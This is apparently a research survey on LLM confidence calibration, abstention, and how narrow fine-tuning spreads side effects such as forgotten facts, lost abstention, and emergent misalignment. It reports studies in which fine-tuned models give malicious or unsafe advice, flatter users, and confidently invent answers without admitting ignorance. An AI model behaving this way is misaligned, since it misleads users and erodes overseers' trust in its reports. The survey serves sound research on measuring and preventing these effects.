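Training GPT-4.1-mini either to rate single answers or to compare questions didn't improve its performance on the other task. The model could learn to pick the question with the higher agreement, and this ability carried over to medicine, law and misconceptions. But after training to rate single answers, it did slightly worse on comparisons, by 0.02 on a scale equivalent to AUROC. After training on comparisons, the average calibration error of its single-answer ratings was unchanged, and their AUROC fell by 0.02.

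The training may therefore have improved how the model turns an internal signal into one particular kind of report, without improving the signal itself. This would fit a finding in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model's internal directions for accuracy and for stated confidence are almost perpendicular.

Compared with training on single answers alone, training on both tasks together raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on the three new subjects by another 0.03 and lowered its ECE by 0.04. Llama-3.1-70B improved by similar amounts at rating single answers, but it did worse at comparisons than a model trained only on comparisons. The researchers didn't test abstention, so it is unclear whether a model that learns to state lower percentages would also say "I don't know" more often.

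### What the model learns to detect

A model could predict its own accuracy in at least two ways. It could learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or it could gauge how settled it is on an answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that models learn to do both, but only the second skill transfers broadly.

Researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training data did not include the test topics. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

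The two figures come from different kinds of measurement. The later one comes from a probe, a small added component that computes a number from the model's internal activity. The researchers didn't train the models to write out their confidence, so some of the gain may come from reading the signal directly. The trained copies also lost the ability to answer questions. The experiment shows what a model can learn to detect about itself, but not how well it would report this to a user.

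To find out which signal the probe used, Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with accuracy and with output consistency,

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain to choose one of them. If a model gives option B 97% and each of three others 1%, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if B is right but only 0.01 if B is wrong. A probe that follows consistency can't tell these cases apart.

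On new medical topics, the predictions of the probe in Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On a new type of arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). These questions were multiplications by a single digit, which closely resemble the sums and longer multiplications in the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were given science and medical questions, their predictions again tracked consistency more closely than accuracy.

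From its training questions, a model can learn that it usually gets short sums right and long multiplications wrong, but this doesn't help it judge its accuracy on eye diseases. It can, however, assess how firmly it favours one option on a question about any subject. During training on science and medicine, the probe learned early to track how consistent the model's answers were. It later learned the model's accuracy on particular questions, but this didn't extend to new topics.

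A general sense of how settled an answer is can miss a model's most confident errors, because the model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Better transfer to other domains therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned to notice those errors.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that agreement generalises. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a similar added component on about 568,000 factual questions. Some versions learned from agreement between 20 sampled answers, some from labels recording how often those answers were right, and some from agreement first and then labels. The table shows discrimination on five other sets of factual questions.

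| Training signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.70 |
| Correctness of 1,000 questions | 0.77 |
| Agreement, then correctness of 1,000 questions | 0.84 |
| Correctness of all questions | 0.86 |

Training on agreement alone worked less well than training on the labels, but it was a good first step. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format differs from that of the training questions, the model trained first on agreement and then on labels did better than the one trained only on labels, even when both had all the labels.

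Transfer is less reliable between very different kinds of task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence signals read from a model's internal activity didn't carry over consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested separate programs that estimate whether an AI agent has succeeded, which transferred best between similar tasks. A program trained on seven datasets was better calibrated on a benchmark it hadn't seen than a program trained on that benchmark. The best versions had calibration errors of about 0.12 and 0.14, respectively. Variety in the training data seems to help, and narrow fine-tuning lacks it. In the comparison task, Steyvers and colleagues likewise found little or no transfer from training on a single dataset.

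### Hedges that match the model's own agreement

Researchers can also use agreement among a model's own answers to teach it when to hedge. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten of a model's answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They compared each answer with the other nine and added a hedge based on how many of those didn't contradict it. For example, "likely" stands for 55% to 70%, and "certain" for more than 90%. They then fine-tuned the model on all ten hedged answers to each question.

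In the Henry I example, each "Yorkshire" answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, so the model learns to say Yorkshire is likely. Each "Kent" answer agrees with only one of the other nine, so the model also learns to call Kent almost impossible when it gives that answer. Training on every answer, instead of only the most common one, is meant to leave the model's beliefs unchanged.

The researchers scored how well the hedges matched agreement. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the hedges carry no information about agreement.

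| OLMo 2 13B | PopQA (tuned) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The skill transferred almost completely, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. But all three datasets consist of short factual questions, and Eikema and colleagues say that the other two are not strictly out-of-domain. The score also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would score well by reporting that it is certain, so a high score shows that the model accurately reports how much its answers vary but doesn't show that it is well calibrated.

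### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach the skill without a prepared list of confidence scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. They then gave it the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

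$$p(1 - (1-q)^2) - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for stating 100%.

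Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same questions, rewarding only right answers. They tested both on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
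| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

This is probably the strongest evidence for transfer, because the tests measure stated confidence and some are far from the training questions. The large rise in AUROC also shows that the model didn't just lower all its confidence scores. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, although it could answer very few of them.

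The skill is still of limited use to someone who can tolerate few errors. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) measured what share of a model's answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, before more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. For a model trained on HotpotQA with the reward from Damani and colleagues, the share was 12.3% on questions about other subjects. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method raised it to 23.6%, which would still leave the user to check or discard more than three quarters of the answers. The method compares confidence across questions to find the cut-off that would keep errors within a given limit, then rewards right answers above it and wrong answers below it.

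### Whether other fine-tuning moves the same machinery

If training on trivia changes the confidence a model states about law, its reports on the two subjects must share some mechanism. But fine-tuning for another purpose won't necessarily affect that mechanism. In confidence training, every example or reward acts directly on the model's stated confidence. A dataset about invented authors contains no confidence reports, so any change in them must be a side effect.

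Such side effects occurred when Damani and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards only for right answers. Its calibration on other subjects got worse, even though nothing in the training scored its confidence. With 53.9% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46, it must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Before training, its average stated confidence was about 93%, assuming it was overconfident throughout.

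Testing the model only on HotpotQA, the task it was tuned on, would have suggested the opposite. ECE there fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, closer to the confidence the model was already stating.

That experiment applied reinforcement learning to a model with no earlier post-training, so a small supervised fine-tune of a finished assistant may behave differently. Prashant and colleagues tested small supervised fine-tunes, and stated confidence became less reliable after all of them. In both experiments, training may have changed only the confidence numbers the model writes, and neither shows that it damaged the model's internal information about which answers are right.

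The comparison training by Steyvers and colleagues also used examples without confidence scores. It left average expected calibration error (ECE) unchanged on the three new subjects, so further training doesn't always make stated confidence worse. But ECE did change on each subject. It rose from 0.10 to 0.13 on misconceptions and from 0.23 to 0.27 on medicine, and fell from 0.33 to 0.27 on law.

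## How far the effects travel, and when they are absent

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of side effects. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on thousands of questions about made-up cities, such as "Which country is Bergadena in?" If new facts overwrite similar old ones, the model should mostly lose facts about real cities, however a user words the question. If the model has learned to guess, it should guess most readily on questions that resemble the training questions, such as which country an unfamiliar company is in. If the training answers were bad enough to change the model's character, neither the names nor the wording should matter much, and its answers about medicine could get worse too. Distance from the training data can therefore mean distance in subject, in wording, or in the kind of speaker the answers suggest.

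### One unknown attribute

Dang and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads from one kind of fact to others. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them (the known people) and left out the other 1,000 (the unknown people). Then they fine-tuned one copy only on questions about known people. For each of four other copies, they replaced every training question about one attribute with a question about an unknown person, and kept the questions about the other three. They tested all the copies on known people who weren't in the fine-tuning data, and on real-world questions based on Wikidata.

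Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first for the copy trained only on known facts, then for the copy with one unknown attribute. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Unknown attribute | Same attribute | Average of the other three | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 → 25.2 | 53.7 → 52.0 | 19.9 → 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 48.6 | 19.9 → 16.8 |
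| Field of study | 51.9 → 24.4 | 54.7 → 53.7 | 19.9 → 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 → 17.9 | 57.3 → 55.7 | 19.9 → 14.3 |

Accuracy fell by more than half on the affected attribute but by only 1 to 2 points on the other three. It fell by 2 to 6 points on the real-world questions, although they seem further from the training data than the other attributes. The likely reason is that the training data still contained known facts about the other three attributes, which protected them, but nothing that protected the real-world facts. The small losses on the other attributes may therefore understate the losses on subjects that a fine-tune leaves out altogether.

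The researchers had chosen real-world questions that the model could answer at least some of the time, yet even the copy trained only on known facts got 19.9% right. Strict scoring may explain part of this, but the model had probably already lost many real facts while learning the 2,000 invented biographies or the question format.

Larger models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute, 3% on the others and 10% on real-world questions, though the last figure varied widely between attributes. Qwen2.5-1.5B, when trained on real facts instead of facts about invented people, lost 37%, 3% and 7% respectively.

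The harm also depended on whether the training data included familiar examples of the same kind of fact. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions about one attribute with questions whose answers the model didn't know. When they kept the remaining known questions, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown ones dominated. When they deleted the known questions, accuracy fell steeply even with only a few unknown ones. Many narrow fine-tunes resemble the second case. For instance, if a company trains a model on the specifications of its unreleased products, the dataset contains no familiar specifications unless someone adds them.

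### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues link these losses to changes in the model's attention patterns. As the share of unknown facts grew, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer, and its accuracy fell. If a name doesn't help predict the answer, the model can still lower its training loss by relying on the rest of the question, which at least indicates whether the answer should be a year or a university.

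To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state. This reduced the losses on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further under the penalty even though accuracy improved, so the amount of attention a name receives can't be the whole explanation.

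One repair, called KnownPatch, is to end training with a small set of known facts. It was tested on a model first trained on data in which all four attributes were wholly unknown. When the known facts made up 20% of all the training data, the model's accuracy on the biography questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and its accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher than that model's. Mixing the same facts in throughout training worked less well. The known facts were about different people from the test questions, so they couldn't have supplied the missing answers. They also helped with an attribute that they didn't cover.

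### Shared wording and shared meaning

Dang and colleagues investigated what causes the damage to spread from one task to another, using questions that require a step of reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. They trained the model on one such task with unknown people, then tested it with reworded questions about known people.

| Test question | Tokens shared with the training question | Accuracy lost (%) |
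|---|---|---|
| Same task, same wording | 100% | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9 |

Asking whether the birth year is even, which changes one word and reverses the meaning, did much more harm than asking whether the year, "when considered as an integer", falls among the odd values. Dang and colleagues conclude that errors spread mainly through shared wording. But the questions in this test were all close in meaning, since answering them requires the same birth year. The result shows that wording matters a great deal among closely related questions, but provides little evidence about questions on different subjects.

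Shared wording isn't enough by itself, either. Kaplan and colleagues asked about invented and real places in the same words, yet training on a million places named with random identifiers did little harm. In the biography experiments, the known and unknown people always had the same sort of name. Both results make sense if the model's internal vector for a question depends on the name and the surrounding words together, so that training on one question disturbs another only when both are similar. Neither study varied both, so this is a guess.

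### New words in unrelated contexts

Training on a single text can also have side effects. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each ending in one of 12 keywords for a color, place, job or food. In one text, people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. They inserted one text at a time into ordinary fine-tuning data and repeated it for 20 or more steps. After learning the vermilion text, a model also described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion.

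Their score compares the probability of the keyword $w$ before and after training, averaged over test prompts $x$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(w \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(w \mid x)}\right].$$

A ratio can make a small effect look large. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but a user would still almost never see the word. In some cases, though, the new word displaced an answer that the model had previously given with high probability, such as gray for sand.

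The spread depended on how surprising the keyword was. The word tended to spread to other prompts if the model had given it a probability below about 0.1% in the original text before training, and mostly didn't if the probability was higher. This pattern appeared after only three exposures, with 20 training steps between them. It also fits the upper limit on damage that Prashant and colleagues derived, which is highest when the loss is high.

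Sun and colleagues tested the role of surprise by rewriting the texts to lead up to the keyword gradually. For example, a text about a vermilion banana now first called the fruit bright red-orange. The rewriting cut the score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2, a Google model, and by about 50% in two small open models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the score by 96% in PaLM-2, and the model still retained the text. The researchers don't know why the effect spreads as it does or why discarding the largest changes works.

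The effect was much weaker on unrelated themes. A model that had learned the vermilion text was far more likely to misuse the word when asked about colors than when asked about countries or jobs, though some effect remained there too. The prompts about sand and skin, like the text, call for a color. Sun and colleagues measured token probabilities, so their results show that fine-tuning can move probability away from well-supported answers, but they didn't measure whether the model became less well calibrated overall.

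### Distance inside the model

Researchers can measure how close a model's internal vectors are for two prompts, rather than choosing one kind of similarity in advance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 822 user requests that a model could answer maliciously. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each request's vector lay from the average vector for the training prompts. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave more malicious answers to requests whose vectors had been closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and malicious answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

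The correlation is probably weaker for single requests, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the layer that gave the best result. For the advice datasets, the nearest requests also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended requests leave more room for a malicious answer.

Still, the result is a problem for the simplest version of the character view, in which a careless or malicious speaker takes over on every subject at once, so distance shouldn't matter. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to behave like an evil character, the malice of its answers showed no link with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't change the model's persona. A weaker conclusion also fits, that fine-tuning does change the character, but more strongly in situations that resemble the training data. That resemblance depends partly on format. Rewriting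 datasets in a different format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into code functions, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

There is also evidence that similarity of character affects how far a trained habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models under 15 different system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. Some prompts described a helpful assistant and others a distinctive role. Each training run taught one of four habits, including flattery and mentioning goblins. The habit usually appeared under other prompts too if the training prompt left the model's internal state close to its default, but tended to stay with the training prompt if that prompt moved the state further away. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the habit was confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for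 Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This distance is between the training context and the model's default character, not between subjects, and none of the four habits concerned confidence. Still, the result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the model no special role, is most likely to spread a habit widely.

### Predicting the effect on other subjects

If the effects spread in a regular pattern, developers could estimate side effects on other subjects from what they see on the tuned one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, using five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, or flattering answers on law or medicine, and varied settings such as the learning rate. They then compared how often each trait appeared on the tuned subject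 and on others, such as home repair and finance.

The two rates fall roughly on a straight line after a probit transformation. The probit $z$ of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The line is

$$z_{\text{other}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{tuned}}.$$

A smaller slope $\beta$ means the trait grows more slowly on the other subject as it grows on the tuned one. When the researchers trained a model on medicine and tested it on home-repair questions, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. The table uses these two slopes, each with an invented intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5.

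| Unsafe answers, tuned subject | Unsafe answers elsewhere, first layers trained | Unsafe answers elsewhere, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

In this example, training the last layers lowers the trait's rate on other subjects only once the trait is common on the tuned subject. The measurements follow a similar pattern. Among pairs of runs with about the same rate on the tuned subject, training the last layers lowered the rate on other subjects by a median of only 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points where the trait appeared in at least half of the answers on the tuned subject.

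When the researchers trained all layers, the models fell on roughly the same line regardless of family or size. LoRA and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, hardly changed the slope and reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a few were much worse. In OLMo-3-7B, the effect of training on unsafe sports advice spread to medicine with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

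Flattery, by contrast, appeared about as often on other subjects as on the one used for fine-tuning, and the choice of layers made little difference. Some habits may therefore weaken very little on less related subjects, at least among those on which people ask for advice.

Neither trait concerned confidence. The instructions for judging flattery mention overconfidently confirming a user's mistakes, but the score measures whether the model agreed too readily, not whether its certainty matched its accuracy. The same dependence on layers appeared in reading-comprehension scores, so it isn't limited to character traits. A researcher could plot the share of unhedged answers in the same way to see whether it also follows a line.

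### The case for little or no distant effect

Most of the effects weaken as subjects get further from the fine-tuning data, so a developer could argue that a careful small fine-tune leaves distant subjects nearly untouched. In Gekhman and colleagues' linear fit, unknown facts reduced accuracy less than half as much on untrained relations as on trained ones. In the biography experiment, including known examples of the other attributes limited losses on those attributes to a point or two, and adding familiar facts late in training reversed most of the damage from unknown ones.

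Training on bad answers causes wider problems, but most developers don't do it deliberately. In the EMERGE benchmark, the matched controls trained on good answers barely changed, and two of the eight models hallucinated no more than before after training on bad ones. Schreiber and Goldstein usually avoided a significant loss of truthfulness by stopping training earlier, and the models still learned nearly all of the task. A developer who uses correct answers, includes familiar facts and stops early removes most of the known causes of harm.

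This argument is convincing for accuracy on common questions but weaker for other behavior, partly because correct-looking data isn't always harmless. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment on unrelated questions, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Upvoted answers can be blunt or wrong, so this isn't a test of perfect data, but they are close to what a careful developer might collect.

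The measured size of a distant effect also depends on how the answers are scored. Mukherjee and colleagues had a second judge rate the same answers by the stricter standard used in the original insecure-code study. Under their own standard, 25.4% of the answers about medicine and home repair were unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the stricter one. On home repair, the gap between models trained on bad and good medical advice was 34 to 96 points by their own standard and at most 10 by the stricter one. A model can also have a low overall score even though one behavior has changed. Domingues and colleagues found that models that scored almost the same on a standard eight-question test could differ widely in how much they deceived, flattered or hallucinated.

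Small tests also miss small changes. If a model gets 70% of 400 questions right before fine-tuning, a drop of up to about 6 points could be chance, assuming its errors before and after are independent. Using the same questions both times makes the comparison more sensitive, but a modest change can still go undetected.

The reassuring results concern whether answers are right, harmful or false. Dang and colleagues counted exact matches and didn't test whether the model would admit ignorance. The early-stopping experiments and EMERGE didn't measure models' stated confidence. Measurements of stated confidence after careful fine-tuning are less reassuring. With Prashant and colleagues' gentler schedule, accuracy on questions about misconceptions fell only slightly, but stated confidence became much less reliable, which a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed.

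## Whether the model loses its sense of what it knows or stops reporting it

When fine-tuning makes a model's confidence less reliable on unrelated subjects, the model may have lost the internal signal that separates answers it knows from answers it is guessing, or the signal may be intact but no longer control what the model writes. A developer can probably fix the second problem easily by changing how the model words its answers. If the signal is gone, training the model to hedge would only make it hedge in the wrong places. Researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text, to tell the two problems apart.

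### How a probe reads the signal

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers ask a model many questions, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a small formula, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* gives as

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability, so that a score of 1.5 becomes 82%. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations must contain information about whether the answer is right.

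A probe can be more reliable than the model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained only on trivia stayed calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, the model's stated confidence had more than twice the calibration error it had on trivia. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy.

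A probe might also rely on wording, for example by learning that long questions tend to get wrong answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tests for this with a classifier given only the words and lengths of the questions and answers. The classifier predicted whether a model's second attempt would be right with an AUROC of 0.585, close to chance.

Sometimes a probe adds little because the signal is already visible in the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found this with yes-or-no judgements. The gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid cases well, and a probe improved on it by only 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Yet the models often answered wrongly because the gap was too high or too low by a constant amount. Correcting this offset raised accuracy from 85% to 94% in the 8-billion-parameter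 model, and from 50% to 81% in a much smaller one. Fine-tuning could cause a similar fault by lowering the score for "I don't know" by the same amount on every question. The model might then never decline to answer, even though its scores still ranked the questions correctly.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compares the internal signal of accuracy with the confidence a model reports, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question to measure the model's accuracy. They fitted one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%. The two probes' directions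 were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. The paper concludes that a model has a good estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating confidence.

The right angle alone is weak evidence for this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can even give related predictions, because the covariance of their outputs is

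$$w_{\text{acc}}^\top\,\Sigma\,w_{\text{conf}},$$

where $\Sigma$ records which activations rise and fall together. A right angle guarantees zero covariance only if all the activations vary independently and by the same amount. The result also depends on the method and the prompt. When the researchers instead compared average activations for high and low values of each quantity, the similarity reached 0.26. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, it fell as low as −0.63.

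The steering experiments, which add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it writes, are more convincing. Adding the stated-confidence direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction computed only from mathematics also changed stated confidence on trivia, exam questions and misconceptions, though its effect on Qwen2.5-7B was small.

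The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each mathematics problem and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. Calibration error (ECE) fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures show improvements of about four, eleven and three times. The models' activations contained enough information for much better-calibrated reports than the models gave.

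The study didn't test narrow fine-tuning. Its closest experiment took directions from models without post-training and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The directions still worked, lowering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average confidence from 88% to 39%. The mechanism for stating confidence therefore seems to survive post-training. But the experiment used the confidence direction, so it doesn't show that the accuracy signal survives too.

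### What LoRA training does to the signal

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 2,500 questions from one dataset at a time, using LoRA and two variants of it. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on new questions from the same dataset. TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions must be answered from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. The table shows how well two signals separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) in the untuned model and after LoRA training.

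| Dataset | Model | Probability of the answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.698 → 0.762 | 0.753 → 0.722 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.719 → 0.782 | 0.760 → 0.727 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral-7B | 0.679 → 0.789 | 0.775 → 0.728 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.815 → 0.866 | 0.809 → 0.864 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 → 0.897 | 0.856 → 0.865 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.757 → 0.869 | 0.867 → 0.868 |
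| SQuAD | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| SQuAD | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.668 → 0.744 | 0.736 → 0.741 |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 0.703 → 0.725 | 0.781 → 0.745 |

Wrong answers became easier to detect from the output in every case, although accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points on average. Measures based on agreement between repeated answers mostly improved too, and full fine-tuning had similar effects. Before training, the probe detected wrong answers better than the answer's probability did in eight of the nine cases, but afterwards it did so in only two. Training on a subject seems to have brought the output closer to what the activations already contained.

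Hu and colleagues link the gains to more uniform answers and don't claim that they show better awareness of uncertainty. When given examples of short answers, the untuned Llama model produced answers of more uniform length on SQuAD, and detection improved. Neither happened on TriviaQA or NQ-Open.

The results for NQ-Open are the best evidence that fine-tuning can weaken the signal itself. The probe's score fell by 0.01 to 0.05 for all nine combinations of model and training method. Hu and colleagues fitted new probes to the tuned models, so the signal can't simply have moved to another direction at the same strength. But the drops are small, and they don't appear on TriviaQA, which has the same kind of question.

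After fine-tuning, the models almost stopped declining to answer. On 1,805 questions from NQ-Open, refusals fell from 106 to 3 in the Llama model, from 98 to 3 in Qwen and from 68 to 5 in Mistral. The same training made wrong answers easier to detect from their probabilities, so a model can stop saying it doesn't know even when its output contains more information about its errors. All of these tests used the dataset the models were tuned on.

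### Models that stop declining questions

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, tested abstention on questions further from the training data. One question asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Llama3-8B-Instruct finished its original training before then and replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After standard fine-tuning on PISTOL, an unrelated synthetic dataset, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died, and after LoRA training it named Ringo Starr.

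Shen and colleagues measured abstention with a separate set of questions that the model couldn't be expected to answer. They fine-tuned it on PISTOL, on TOFU (facts about invented authors), or on news from the first half of 2025. The table gives the share of replies that human judges accepted as admitting a lack of knowledge.

| Training method | Tuned on PISTOL | Tuned on TOFU | Tuned on recent news |
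|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Replay (mixing in other data) | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The researchers checked that the untuned model could abstain appropriately but don't report how often it did so on this set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate also fell to 0% after standard fine-tuning on each dataset.

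They then plotted the Llama model's final-layer activations. Before tuning, questions about familiar facts were grouped apart from questions about the invented material in PISTOL and TOFU. After standard fine-tuning on PISTOL, all three sets overlapped, even though the model had never seen the TOFU questions. LoRA had a similar effect. The overlap suggests that the model lost the signal separating what it knows from what it doesn't, but the plot shows only a few combinations of thousands of activations. Hu and colleagues warn against inferring too much from such plots, and a probe that used all the activations might still separate the groups. The final layer also feeds directly into the output, so it would probably change in any model that had started answering everything, even if earlier layers still held the signal.

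Shen and colleagues support their account with a bound on how much abstention can change:

$$|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)| \le L\,\|W_U\|\;\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta - h_{\theta_0}\|.$$

Here $A$ is the model's average tendency to decline questions it should decline. The weights before and after tuning are $\theta_0$ and $\theta$, and $h$ is the final-layer activation. The matrix $W_U$ converts activations into token scores, and $L$ limits how sharply the tendency to decline responds to those scores. A large drop in $A$ therefore requires a large shift in the final activations, but the bound doesn't determine what kind. Moving every question's activations by the same amount could stop all refusals and still leave the activations for known and unknown questions as far apart as before.

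Their remedy, SEAT, freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the weights. It also copies each training example, replacing its subject with a made-up one, and uses a KL penalty like Kaplan and colleagues' to keep the model's predictions on the copy close to those of the untuned model.

With PISTOL, freezing weights alone gave an abstention rate of 80.6%, the penalty alone gave 63.0%, and the two together gave 95.4%. The tuned models still recalled 99.1% of familiar facts, so they weren't just declining everything. SEAT may preserve the model's sense of what it knows, its reporting of that sense, or both, so we can't tell from its success which of them standard fine-tuning damages.

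### Evidence that the signal survives

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this directly in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separated answerable questions from questions with a false premise, then fine-tuned the model on HotpotQA. Fine-tuning made the model much worse at declining unanswerable questions, but the same probes still separated the two kinds of question well without refitting. The signal had therefore survived in much the same direction.

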